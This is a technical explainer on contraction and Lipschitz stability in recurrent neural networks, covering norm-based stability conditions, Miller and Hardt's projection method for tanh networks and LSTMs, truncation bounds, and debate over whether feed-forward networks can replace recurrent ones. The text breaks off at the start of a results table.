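# Lipschitz stability of recurrent neural networks: contraction bounds and predictable behaviour under perturbation

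## What stability means for a recurrent network, and what it promises

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers train such networks to recognise speech, model language and reproduce the behaviour of machines from recorded measurements. Each hidden state depends on the one before it, so an error at one step passes on to later steps, where it may die out or grow, depending largely on the network's weights.

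The stability theory of recurrent networks gives conditions under which errors die out. Its central property is contraction, which means that each update of the hidden state brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor, whatever the current input. In a contracting network, the influence of the starting state fades and the effects of small input disturbances stay bounded. Researchers therefore argue that such a network behaves more predictably than one without the constraint.

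Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, note that training can produce an unstable model even when the system behind the data is stable, and that small changes to a recurrent network's input can change its output dramatically. Researchers still use contraction for such reasons. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) imposes it on a network that estimates the state of a physical system, so that the estimator's arbitrary starting state ceases to matter. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), on robot control, adds a limit on how much disturbed measurements can affect the network's output.

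### The update and its two constants

A recurrent network computes its hidden state by the rule

hₜ = φ(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where hₜ is the hidden state at step t, xₜ is the input at that step and φ is the state transition. In the simplest common network φ(h, x) = tanh(Wh + Ux). W and U are matrices of trained weights, and tanh is an S-shaped function that maps each coordinate to a number between −1 and 1.

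The usual measure of distance between two states h and h′ is the Euclidean norm ‖h − h′‖, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs.

The state transition takes two arguments, so it has two such constants. Lₓ is its Lipschitz constant in the input, with the state held fixed. Its Lipschitz constant in the state, with the input held fixed, bears the name contraction factor and the symbol λ when it is below 1:

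‖φ(h, x) − φ(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖ for all states h, h′ and all inputs x.

Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a recurrent model stable when it meets this condition. In the tanh network, the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so tanh never lengthens a difference, and the distance between the two new states is at most ‖W(h − h′)‖. That is at most ‖W‖‖h − h′‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. If ‖W‖ is below 1, the network contracts with λ = ‖W‖. By the same reasoning, Lₓ is at most ‖U‖. The argument also applies to any slope-restricted activation, meaning an activation function whose slope stays between two known limits. If the steepest slope is L, the condition becomes ‖W‖ < 1/L.

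### Fading gaps and bounded disturbances

Start two copies of a contracting network from different states and give both the same inputs. Each update multiplies the distance between them by at most λ, so after t steps

‖hₜ − h′ₜ‖ ≤ λᵗ‖h₀ − h′₀‖.

With λ = 0.9 a gap of 1 falls below 0.01 after 44 steps. With λ = 0.99 this can take 459 steps.

Now start both copies from the same state, but disturb the input of one of them by at most δ at every step. Write eₜ for the distance between the two states. The old gap contributes at most λeₜ₋₁ to the new one, and the current disturbance adds at most Lₓδ:

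eₜ ≤ λeₜ₋₁ + Lₓδ.

Applying this inequality repeatedly from e₀ = 0 gives eₜ ≤ Lₓδ(1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵗ⁻¹). The sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − λ), so a disturbance that lasts forever moves the state by at most Lₓδ/(1 − λ).

With Lₓ = 1, δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.9, the limit is 0.1. With λ = 0.99, it is 1.0, half the range of a tanh unit. The one-unit linear network hₜ = 0.99hₜ₋₁ + xₜ reaches this limit. A constant shift of 0.01 in its input moves the state by 0.63 after 100 steps and by 1.0 in the long run. A network that meets the definition of stability can therefore still be a hundred times more sensitive to a lasting disturbance than to a momentary one.

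In a stable recurrent network, the effect of a momentary disturbance fades. For a tanh-type network whose recurrent matrix has norm at most ρ < 1, *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) bounds the sensitivity of the state at step t to the starting state by ρᵗ, and its sensitivity to an input at step s by a constant times ρ to the power t − s − 1. As *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) explains, this follows from the chain rule, because each further step between an input and the output multiplies the derivative by another factor below 1. A contracting network loses its memory of distant inputs for the same reason. Gradient descent depends on the same products of derivatives, so gradients cannot explode in stable models. This was Miller and Hardt's motive for studying them.

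If the input x stays constant, the state settles at the same resting point wherever it starts, and a change in x moves that point by at most Lₓ/(1 − λ) times the size of the change. If the input drifts by r at each step, the resting point moves too, and the state lags behind it by at most λLₓr/(1 − λ)² in the long run. Bullo, Coogan and colleagues prove the continuous-time counterpart in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, where the bound on the lag is likewise proportional to the speed of the drift and inversely proportional to the square of the contraction rate. Because of the square, the bound grows quickly as contraction slows. At λ = 0.9 and Lₓ = 1, a drift of 0.01 per step already allows a lag of 0.9.

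### The choice of norm

Whether a network contracts depends on how one measures distance. Take a tanh network with two hidden units whose weight matrix W has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Its spectral norm is 2.12, so it fails the test ‖W‖ < 1, yet no gap between two states can grow for long. The second unit receives half of its own previous value, so any gap there at least halves at every step. The first unit receives half of its own previous value plus twice that of the second, so its gap fades too once the second unit's gap has faded.

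A weighted norm makes this visible. In *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2025) define it using an invertible matrix R, so that the weighted length of a vector x is the ordinary length of Rx. If R multiplies the second coordinate by 10 and leaves the first unchanged, W becomes RWR⁻¹ in the new coordinates, a matrix with rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0, 0.5) and spectral norm 0.61. Since tanh acts on each coordinate separately, it cannot lengthen a gap, however the individual coordinates are rescaled. The network therefore contracts in the weighted norm with λ = 0.61.

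In the ordinary norm, the gap between the two states may still grow for a few steps. The table shows the length of a tiny gap that starts in the second unit while both states are close to zero, where tanh has a slope of almost 1. Lengths are given as multiples of the initial gap.

| Step | Gap in unit 1 | Gap in unit 2 | Ordinary length | Weighted length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
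| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.06 | 5.39 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.02 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.51 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.0625 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.031 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The weighted length of a vector is between one and ten times its ordinary length, so the gap after t steps, measured in ordinary length, is at most 10 × 0.61ᵗ times the initial gap. For this reason, Manchester and colleagues define a contracting model by a bound of the form Kαᵗ, where α is below 1 but the constant K may exceed 1. A heavier weight lowers α but raises K. Multiplying the second coordinate by 100, for example, gives an α of 0.51 and a K of 100. K also enters the disturbance bound. If U is the identity and δ = 0.01, the weighted norm limits the state's movement to 0.26, whereas a steady shift of 0.01 in the second input moves the linear version of this network by only 0.08. *On Three Generalizations of Contraction*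 (Sontag, Margaliot and Tuller, 2014) broadens the definition further to include systems that begin to contract only after a small transient. Some of its examples do not contract in any norm.

The eigenvalues of W, which are both 0.5 here, can't replace norms in a stability test for a tanh network. They would be enough for a linear system, which is stable exactly when its spectral radius, the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue, is below 1. In a tanh network the effective matrix is W multiplied by the current slopes, so it changes from step to step, and the eigenvalues of different matrices don't determine whether their product grows or shrinks. Manchester and colleagues give a pair of matrices, one with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), the other with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5). Each has spectral radius 0.5, but their average has spectral radius 1.25, and applying the two in alternation can quadruple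 a vector every two steps.

A suitable norm usually has to be computed. For several classes of continuous-time network, Davydov and colleagues find the best weights for the norm by linear programming. Another method uses a linear matrix inequality, which requires a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns to be positive definite. Convex optimisation can check this condition. *An incremental input-to-state stability condition for a generic class of recurrent neural networks* (2022) derives such an inequality, in which the unknown matrix P defines the norm and must have a structure that fits the network's nonlinearities. These searches do not always succeed, sometimes because the network lacks a unique response to each input history. *State-space systems as dynamic generative models* (2024) describes two-by-two matrices whose norm, under the best rescaling of the coordinates, is above 1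 but as close to it as one likes. The network can still have more than one response to the same input history, so a norm just above 1 does not guarantee a unique response.

### Origins

The mathematics of contraction predates recurrent networks. Banach's fixed-point theorem concerns maps that shrink all distances, and mathematicians extended the idea to trajectories of differential equations in the middle of the twentieth century. In 2005 Jouffroy's *Some ancestors of contraction analysis* traced most of the later results to a 1949 paper by D. C. Lewis, who showed that any two solutions approach each other under a suitable measure of length. Seifert, Opial and Hartman published related results between 1958 and 1961, though neither Seifert nor Opial seems to have known of Lewis's work. The standard modern reference is a 1998 paper by Lohmiller and Slotine, who let the measure of length vary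 across the state space. Davydov and Bullo (2024) credit them with the term "contraction analysis". Jouffroy considers the differential method more of an advance than the theorems, because it tracks infinitesimal gaps between solutions instead of the error relative to one chosen solution.

Jin, Nikiforuk and Gupta (1994), in *Absolute stability conditions for discrete-time recurrent neural networks*, derived sufficient conditions that can be checked directly from the weight matrix, partly by a change of coordinates like the one above. Miller and Hardt credit them with the condition ‖W‖ < 1/L. In a separate line of work, Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, proposed fixing the recurrent weights at mostly random values and training only the output layer. This works only if the state depends on the input history and not on the starting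 state, which became known as the echo state property. Jaeger corrected part of one of the report's definitions in 2010. Practitioners often tune such a network by its spectral radius, but the sufficient condition concerns the largest singular value, as *A local Echo State Property through the largest Lyapunov exponent* (2014) stresses, and the two differ for most matrices. Basterrech (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of the Echo State Property*, examined networks that meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, and found that the actual boundary of the property was closer to the sufficient condition.

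### What exactly a bound covers

"Stable" can refer to several guarantees, and a network may have one without another. Much early work proved that a network whose input does not change settles at one particular equilibrium. Contraction is stronger because, as *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) emphasises, it depends on neither the input nor a chosen equilibrium. It is also stronger than boundedness. Each component of a tanh network's state stays between −1 and 1, but nearby trajectories may still diverge rapidly within those limits, as Manchester and colleagues point out. Contraction rules out such chaos because it makes the largest Lyapunov exponent negative. This exponent is the long-run average rate, per step, at which a tiny gap between trajectories grows or shrinks.

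The echo state property is related to contraction but weaker. Ortega and Rossmannek (2025) define it in *Echoes of the Past* to mean that every input sequence that reaches back indefinitely has exactly one matching sequence of states. They distinguish it from state forgetting, where two starting states lead to the same behaviour under one input, and from fading memory, where the state depends continuously on the input history and old inputs count for little. Earlier authors had treated the three as interchangeable, in part because their proofs derived them all from some form of contraction. None of the definitions includes a rate, so one cannot use them to compute a number such as 44 steps or 0.1. Even a "uniformly state contracting" network, as defined in *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026), need only keep the gap between states below some sequence that tends to zero,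 however slowly.

Contraction alone does not limit sensitivity to the input either. The network hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + 1000xₜ halves the gap between any two states at each step if they receive the same input, yet a lasting input shift of 0.01 eventually moves its state by 20. If xₜ² replaces 1000xₜ, the network still contracts, but Lₓ is no longer finite over all possible inputs. *BoBDeLaN* therefore defines the fading influence of the starting state separately from the sensitivity to disturbed measurements. So does *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (2025), which is about shrinking trained networks without losing contraction or robustness.

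A gain bound γ is an upper limit on the change in the output sequence divided by the change in the input sequence. Manchester and colleagues compare two runs from the same starting state and measure both changes by the square root of the sum of squares over all steps. If the output is a function of the state with Lipschitz constant M, the constants of the update give the bound γ = MLₓ/(1 − λ). Calculating a bound directly for the whole network often gives a smaller value. A gain bound does not imply contraction, because if the output does not depend on part of the state, that part can diverge even when γ is small.

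Incremental input-to-state stability combines both effects. It requires that the gap between two trajectories stay below a fading term from the initial gap plus a term that depends on the gap between the inputs. For a contracting network with finite Lₓ the inequality reads

‖hₜ − h′ₜ‖ ≤ λᵗ‖h₀ − h′₀‖ + Lₓδ/(1 − λ),

where δ is now the largest difference between the two inputs at any step. The general definition allows other forms of decay and other dependence on the inputs.

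Any of these bounds may hold globally, for all states and inputs, or only in some region. A regional bound is often much tighter, but it applies only while the trajectories remain in the region, which requires a separate proof. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* proves that no admissible input can drive its estimator's state out of a given bounded set. Miller and Hardt use a looser, "data-dependent" notion. They take input sequences from the data and use gradient ascent to search for the pair of hidden states that one update pulls apart the most. This search can miss the worst pair, so its result is a lower bound on the true factor. Attacks on a network's outputs likewise give only a lower bound on its sensitivity, whereas a certificate is a proved upper bound for every input in a stated set.

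### From a gain bound to a fixed decision

When the network classifies, a gain bound yields a guarantee about the decision itself. The network computes one score per class and selects the class with the highest. The margin m is the lead of the highest score over the runner-up. If the input changes by a distance d, the vector of scores moves by at most γd, and the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2·γd, since the worst case lowers one score and raises the other equally. The decision cannot change as long as this is less than m, that is, within the radius

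d < m/(√2·γ).

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) state the theorem for a general family of norms; the factor is √2 for the Euclidean norm. They argue in its favour that it takes little computation, since once γ is known, a single run of the network gives the margin and therefore the radius.

The radius for a recurrent classifier depends on how the disturbance is measured over time. With γ = 10 and m = 2, the radius is 0.14 for the disturbance of the whole sequence, which allows only 0.014 per step if an adversary spreads it evenly over 100 steps. If the decision instead depends only on the final state, with λ = 0.9 and Lₓ = M = 1, the limit Lₓδ/(1 − λ) applies directly to that state, and the decision stays the same under a disturbance of up to 0.14 at every step, however long the sequence. Both results are correct, and the tenfold difference comes entirely from how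 disturbances are added up over time.

The task also limits how large the radii can be. If two input sequences lie 0.1 apart and belong to different classes, the radii around them cannot add up to more than 0.1 for any network that classifies both correctly.

### The argument for predictable behaviour

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case for stability runs roughly as follows.

1. In use, the inputs stay within a distance δ, at every step, of input sequences on which developers have tested the network.
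2. The network contracts with a known factor λ on all states and inputs that can occur, and Lₓ and M are known and finite.
3. It follows from these two premises that, once the effect of the starting state has faded, the outputs in use stay within MLₓδ/(1 − λ) of the tested outputs.
4. A deviation of that size does not matter for the task, for instance because the margin is larger.
5. The tested outputs were acceptable.

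Conclusion: the outputs in use will be acceptable.

The third step is a theorem, so only the other steps can be disputed. Closeness to a tested sequence is a demanding condition. It is plausible for sensor noise on a machine that repeats the same movements, but much less so for text, where replacing one word can change the input a lot. Manchester and colleagues value contraction for a different reason, which is that it holds for every input, including the untried ones a model is meant to handle. Without closeness, contraction guarantees only that two copies of the network given the same new input will end up in agreement and that their behaviour will not be chaotic. This makes the response repeatable, which helps with debugging and simulation, but gives no reason to think the response is acceptable.

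The second and fourth premises are hard to satisfy together in practice. A bound that covers all states and inputs is often loose, and at λ = 0.99 the permitted deviation may be too large to be useful. Restricting the bound to a smaller region makes it tighter, but the guarantee then holds only within that region. The premises also assume that the disturbance is external. If the network's output affects its next input, a bound on the network alone is not enough to determine how the feedback loop behaves.

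Correctness depends entirely on the fifth premise. A network that gives the same output whatever it receives has λ = 0 and Lₓ = 0, so it is perfectly stable but useless. Less extreme versions of this failure are easy to produce, because shrinking the weights reduces sensitivity to both noise and meaningful differences. Similarly, Brau and colleagues point out that if a classifier is confidently wrong on an input, its certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the surrounding neighbourhood.

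A network may still be hard to disturb even if nobody can prove that it is contracting. Brau and colleagues insist that robustness and the ability to certify it are logically independent. A failed stability test, like the spectral norm of 2.12 in the two-unit example, can result from a poor choice of norm as easily as from an unstable network.

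## Projecting tanh networks and LSTMs onto the stable set

The most direct way to get a contracting network is to train an ordinary one and correct its weights whenever they break the stability condition. Miller and Hardt did this for the tanh network and the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in *Stable Recurrent Models*, released in 2018 and revised in 2019. Their aim was to explain why feed-forward networks could replace recurrent ones, rather than to improve robustness. Feed-forward networks carry no state and compute each output from a fixed number of recent inputs, yet practitioners in translation, speech synthesis and language modelling were switching to them with seemingly little or no loss of accuracy. Miller and Hardt proved that a feed-forward network can closely approximate any stable recurrent one. From experiments, they argued that the recurrent networks people train are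 already stable on real data, or can be made stable with little loss of performance.

### Clipping the singular values

The tanh network hₜ = tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ) contracts when ‖W‖ < 1, because W multiplies the distance between two states by at most ‖W‖ and tanh never increases it. Ordinary training does not keep W within this limit. In one unconstrained tanh language model, Miller and Hardt measured a norm of about 7.9 at the end of training. To enforce the limit, they project W after every gradient step. They use the singular value decomposition to find W's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular axes. The largest of these is ‖W‖. The projection reduces every singular value of 1 or more to just below 1 and leaves the rest of the decomposition unchanged. This gives the matrix within the limit that is closest to W, measured by the sum of squared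 differences between entries.

For example, the two-unit network from the discussion of norms has a matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), whose singular values are 2.12 and 0.12. Cutting the larger one to 1 changes the rows to about (0.25, 0.94) and (−0.06, 0.25). This weakens the strong connection from the second unit to the first, as intended. But each unit also retains only half as much of its own previous value as before, and the first unit now has a small effect on the second, where it had none before. The network didn't need these changes to be stable, because it was already contracting in a weighted norm. *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* makes the same objection with a matrix of norm 1.44, and proposes a model in which training adjusts the weighted norm along with the weights.

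The projection is also slow. Miller and Hardt report that it made training about ten times longer in a network with 1,500 hidden units. Some later authors add a penalty to the training loss instead. Others have applied the hard limit to larger systems. *Diagnosing and Preventing Instabilities in Recurrent Video Processing* (2020) uses it in networks that process video frame by frame, where the state transition consists of several convolutional layers. The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole transition, so limiting each norm during training can keep the transition contracting.

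The constraint guarantees only limited robustness. It allows λ = 0.999 and leaves the input matrix U unconstrained, so the bound Lₓδ/(1 − λ) on the effect of a lasting disturbance can still be very large.

### The LSTM and its row sums

The LSTM, which dates from 1997, was for many years the standard recurrent network for language. Its state consists of two vectors of equal length, the cell c and the output h. At each step the network computes three gates, whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1, and a candidate z, whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1:

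f = σ(W_f h + U_f x), i = σ(W_i h + U_i x), o = σ(W_o h + U_o x), z = tanh(W_z h + U_z x).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1/4. The new state is

c₊ = f ∘ c + i ∘ z, h₊ = o ∘ tanh(c₊),

where ∘ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell survives, the input gate i how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate o how much of the cell appears in h. With a forget gate close to 1, a cell can hold a value for a long time.

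Stability is hard to prove because of the product f ∘ c. A change in h changes the forget gate, and the effect on the new cell is proportional to c. If c could grow without limit, the state transition would have no finite Lipschitz constant. Miller and Hardt therefore begin by bounding c. If the weights and inputs are bounded, the forget gate's largest possible value, F, is less than 1. Each step retains at most a fraction F of the old cell and adds at most 1, so no coordinate of c can exceed 1/(1 − F) in absolute value.

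Their Proposition 2 then limits the row sums of the four recurrent matrices. Write ‖W‖∞ for the largest total of absolute values in any row of W. The conditions are

‖W_i‖∞ < 1 − F, ‖W_o‖∞ < 1 − F, ‖W_z‖∞ ≤ (1 − F)/4, ‖W_f‖∞ < (1 − F)².

A gap in h reaches the next state through all four matrices. Three of them act through a gate with slope at most 1/4, and the effect of W_f is then multiplied by a cell value of up to 1/(1 − F). Under the conditions, each matrix contributes at most (1 − F)/4 times the old gap, and three contribute strictly less, so the total is below 1 − F times the old gap. A gap in c passes through the forget gate and contributes at most F times the old gap. The two contributions sum to less than the old gap, so the state contracts.

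The gap here is measured by its largest coordinate. One LSTM step may still lengthen the gap in the Euclidean norm, because a vector with n coordinates can be √n times as long as its largest coordinate. For that norm, Miller and Hardt prove stability only over several steps taken together, with the required number growing with the logarithm of the number of units. They do not settle whether a single step also contracts. Old states still fade, because the Euclidean gap obeys a bound of the form Kαᵗ, with K = √n.

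In training, they enforce the conditions with fixed numbers:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Input coordinates | ±0.75 |
| Forget-gate bias | ±0.25 |
| Row sums of U_f | 0.25 |
| Row sums of W_f | 0.128 |
| Row sums of W_i and W_o | 0.36 |
| Row sums of W_z | 0.091 |

The first four limits keep the forget gate below σ(0.128 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25), which is about 0.64. The last two limits follow from that value. Rescaling rows takes much less computation than a singular value decomposition.

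The conditions limit how long an LSTM can retain information. With a forget gate of at most 0.64, less than 1% of a cell's content survives 11 steps unless the network writes it again. The proof also guarantees only slow contraction. If all the weights are at their limits, it gives a contraction factor of about 0.997 per step, and for an LSTM with 1,024 units the bound implies contraction in the Euclidean norm only after more than a thousand steps. Miller and Hardt call the conditions fairly restrictive, and control engineers have since derived other conditions for gated networks.

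### Truncation

The central theorem compares a stable network with a truncated copy, which has the same weights but receives only the last k inputs. To compute its output at step t, the copy starts from the state 0 at step t − k and runs forward. Miller and Hardt call it "feed-forward" only because its context is finite. One can build it as an ordinary network with k layers that share their weights.

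The proof uses the two constants of the update. If no input is longer than B and the zero state stays at zero under a zero input, then the full network's state never becomes longer than LₓB/(1 − λ). That is also the largest possible gap between the two networks when the truncated one starts. From then on both receive the same inputs, so k steps shrink the gap by a factor of λᵏ. If M is the Lipschitz constant of the output function, the two outputs differ by at most ε once

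k ≥ log(MLₓB/((1 − λ)ε)) / log(1/λ).

With M, Lₓ and B all equal to 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, this gives k = 66 at λ = 0.9 and k = 917 at λ = 0.99. A somewhat smaller k is enough for the tanh network, because each coordinate of its state lies between −1 and 1. With 256 units, the norm of the state is at most 16, and k = 735 is enough at λ = 0.99.

If a network is unstable, truncation may fail to approximate it however long the window is. Miller and Hardt give the example hₜ = 2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ with a single input of 1 at the start and zeros afterwards. The full network's output doubles at every step, but the truncated network outputs 0 once the 1 leaves its window, so the error grows without limit for any window length k.

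The theorem is useful for predictability because it shows that a stable network's output depends only on recent inputs, up to a known error. Someone who wants to reproduce a surprising output needs only the last 66 inputs, or the last 917, rather than the whole history. For the same reason, the network cannot use older inputs.

### Why the result extends to training

The truncation theorem so far applies to fixed weights. For training, Miller and Hardt prove that small differences between the gradients of the truncated and full networks do not accumulate over many steps to produce different weights, provided that the step size falls quickly enough.

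Start both networks from the same weights and let dᵢ be the distance between their weights after i steps of gradient descent. At equal weights, the two gradients differ by at most some g. When the weights differ by d, the gradients differ by at most βd more. With step size αᵢ this gives

dᵢ₊₁ ≤ (1 + αᵢβ)dᵢ + αᵢg.

Projecting onto a convex stable set cannot increase the distance. Distant inputs contribute almost nothing to the gradient of a stable network, so g shrinks like kλᵏ as the window k grows. The factor 1 + αᵢβ is a problem because, with a constant step size α, its product over N steps grows exponentially in N. With a step size of α/i, the product grows only like N to the power αβ, and a window proportional to the logarithm of N is enough to offset this growth.

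The assumption matters because many practical learning rates fall more slowly than 1/i. Miller and Hardt tested the bound on small random networks with λ = 0.75, k = 35 and 200 gradient steps. With a step size of 0.01/i, the weights drifted apart about as the bound predicts. The bound failed when the step size was constant or proportional to 1/√i. The proof also requires a smooth state transition, so it covers tanh but not ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

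Even where the assumptions hold, the bound can require a very long window. The constant β grows like 1/(1 − λ)³, and g contains a factor of 1/(1 − λ)². Setting the remaining constants to 1, as above, gives β = 1,000 at λ = 0.9. To keep the two sets of weights within 0.01 of each other over 10,000 steps of size 1/i, the bound then requires a window of about 88,000 inputs, compared with 66 for a network whose weights are fixed. Steps of size 0.001/i reduce this to about 250 inputs, but they add up to only 0.01 over the whole run, so the weights hardly move unless the gradients are large. The theorem is best read as describing how the required window scales with the length of training.

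### What the constraint cost

Miller and Hardt trained both kinds of network, with and without the constraint, on four tasks. On 382 Bach chorales, the network predicts which piano keys come next. In slot filling, it labels each word of a request to an airline, for example marking "Boston" as the departure city. The other two tasks are predicting the next word in Wikitext-2 and the next character in the Penn Treebank, both standard text collections. Perplexity, the measure for word prediction, is roughly the number of equally likely candidates the model has for the next word. Lower is better for every measure except the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

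| Task and measure | Tanh, unconstrained | Tanh, stable | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, negative log-likelihood | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Slot filling, F1 score | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Wikitext-2, perplexity | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Penn Treebank, bits per character | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Projection onto the stable set barely hurts the tanh network's performance, and slightly improves it on Wikitext-2. The LSTM becomes much worse at language modelling. Its perplexity rises by 18%, and its character-level loss rises by half a bit per character, which means it gives the correct character only about 0.7 times the probability that the unconstrained LSTM does. At the character level it is no better than the stable tanh network, so the constraint has removed the whole advantage of using an LSTM there.

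The comparison favours the unconstrained networks because Miller and Hardt searched for the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of units, that worked best without the constraint, then retrained with the constraint at the same settings. A separate search for the stable networks might have narrowed the gap. Other figures suggest that the results depend on such details. In *When recurrent models don't need to be recurrent*, Miller (2018) reported Wikitext-2 perplexities of 92.3 for the unconstrained LSTM and 95.1 for the stable one, a much smaller gap than in the 2019 table. A different version of the paper by Miller and Hardt gives perplexities for a larger tanh network of 168.7 without the constraint and 149.6 with it. A constraint that improves test results by that much is probably acting as a regulariser, which keeps the network from fitting accidents of the training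 data.

The spectral-norm limit did worse on a different kind of problem. *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks* applied it to two-layer ReLU networks trained to imitate a simulated system close to the edge of stability, and found that it "dramatically hinders training". Contraction in an adjustable weighted norm did not slow training. The same paper compared the methods on a prediction task for artificial limbs, inferring the joint angles of a walking person's left leg from the movement of the other limbs. Almost all the networks with the adjustable norm had a lower error than their spectral-norm counterparts, but they also started from better-chosen weights, so the norm may not explain the whole difference. Several of the unconstrained networks were unstable and produced unbounded errors, which is a strong practical reason to constrain networks used in devices attached to people.

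These comparisons all score networks on unperturbed test data. They therefore show how the constraint affects accuracy, but not whether perturbations changed the stable networks' outputs less than those of the unconstrained networks.

### Stability measured on data

Miller and Hardt call the performance gap between stable and unconstrained LSTMs on language tasks illusory. They argue that the unconstrained LSTMs are also stable if we consider only inputs that occur in the data and states that a search can find.

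The gradient ascent described earlier searches for the two states whose distance an update multiplies by the largest factor. Each run uses one input from the training data and takes 1,000 gradient steps from two random states. The largest factor from 20 runs is the estimate of λ. This estimate is above 1 for a single LSTM step. It falls below 1 when about 80 LSTM steps count as one update for the character model, and about 100 for the word model.

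Such a search gives only a lower bound on the true factor, and 20 runs cover few of the possible inputs, so this is evidence of stability but not proof. Contraction over 100 steps is also a much weaker property than contraction at every step. The gap may grow to many times its initial size before it shrinks, and it may shrink slowly. If every 100 steps multiply it by 0.9, it takes 4,400 steps to fall to 1% of its initial size.

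Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A Recurrent Neural Network Without Chaos*, had already observed something similar in an LSTM with 228 units trained on the Penn Treebank. When they fed it real words, two trajectories that started far apart came together after about 70 steps. When they kept the same weights but set all inputs to zero, the network behaved chaotically, and two trajectories that started less than a millionth apart diverged. Stability on the data therefore need not carry over to inputs unlike the data, where a guarantee would be most useful.

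The word "illusory" also conflates the performance an LSTM loses by being stable with the performance it loses by being provably stable. The measurements suggest that an LSTM may lose little by being stable on real text. But a search of this kind cannot certify that an LSTM is stable, and the only LSTMs in the table with a proof of stability are the constrained ones, whose perplexity on Wikitext-2 was 17.5 points worse. That loss comes from satisfying these particular conditions, and Miller and Hardt say weaker conditions might reduce it.

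Miller and Hardt offer two further signs that unconstrained language models make little use of distant inputs. The gradient of the loss with respect to an earlier input fades as the distance grows, though more slowly in the LSTM than in the tanh network, and test performance stops improving once the window is moderately long. But the gradients are averages over the training set, which could hide a few inputs with long-lasting effects. The word models were also trained with gradients that reached back only 35 steps, so training did not directly encourage the use of older inputs. When Miller and Hardt compared weights trained with different windows, they used a 65-step window as a proxy for the full network, so the comparison cannot reveal dependence beyond 65 steps.

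On the Bach chorales, they found a case in which instability helped. They trained unconstrained networks on windows of different lengths and estimated λ for each. Networks trained on short windows reached λ ≈ 3.5 and had a better test likelihood than those trained on longer ones. As the windows grew, λ fell to about 1.5 and the advantage disappeared. Their explanation is that gradients have little room to explode over a short sequence, so training can use an unstable network. Even the lower value is above 1, which does not fit well with the claim that trained networks operate in the stable regime.

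### Can feed-forward networks always replace recurrent ones?

The theorem and experiments lead Miller and Hardt to conjecture that feed-forward networks can always approximate the recurrent networks that people train in practice. They do not conclude that recurrent networks are unnecessary, because a truncated LSTM may still be a useful design, and a feed-forward approximation without shared weights needs k times as many weights.

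Several results supported the conjecture in 2018. Miller cites a convolutional language model that used only 25 words of context and beat a large LSTM on Wikitext-103, a benchmark meant to reward long memory. Another group had found that an LSTM limited to 13 words of context did as well as an unlimited one on a corpus of a billion words. Miller suggests two possible reasons: networks trained with truncated gradients may be unable to learn longer patterns, or, more provocatively, gradient descent may be unable to train any network with a long memory.

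Later experiments contradict the second reason and the word "always". The simplest counterexample is parity, which means reporting whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Changing one early input reverses every later answer, so a network that receives only the last k inputs can only guess on longer random sequences. A contracting network cannot store the parity indefinitely either. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 formal tasks like this and tested them on sequences longer than any in training. Plain recurrent networks and LSTMs solved parity and other tasks that need only a finite number of internal states, while transformers, the feed-forward architecture behind most language models, failed on such tasks. The scores are the best of ten training runs, so they show what gradient descent can find rather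 than what it usually finds, but this is enough to refute a claim about all trained networks.

The conjecture was about practice, and tracking a changing state also matters in more practical tasks than parity, which is artificial. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) trained networks to predict the text of Python sessions, which requires tracking the variables. Recurrent networks with a linear state update learned to do this and generalised reliably, whereas transformers failed even when the training text often revealed the variables' values.

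Results on ordinary language modelling are mixed. *ParaRNN* (2025) trained classical nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel at large scale and found them competitive with modern language models. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared several architectures at 7 billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens, including the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. The paper's own model, also called M²RNN, is a nonlinear recurrent network whose state is a matrix instead of a vector. It tracked permutations of three objects perfectly at lengths not used in training. The retrieval score is the average accuracy, in percent, on six tasks that require finding facts in a given text.

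| Network | Wikitext perplexity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
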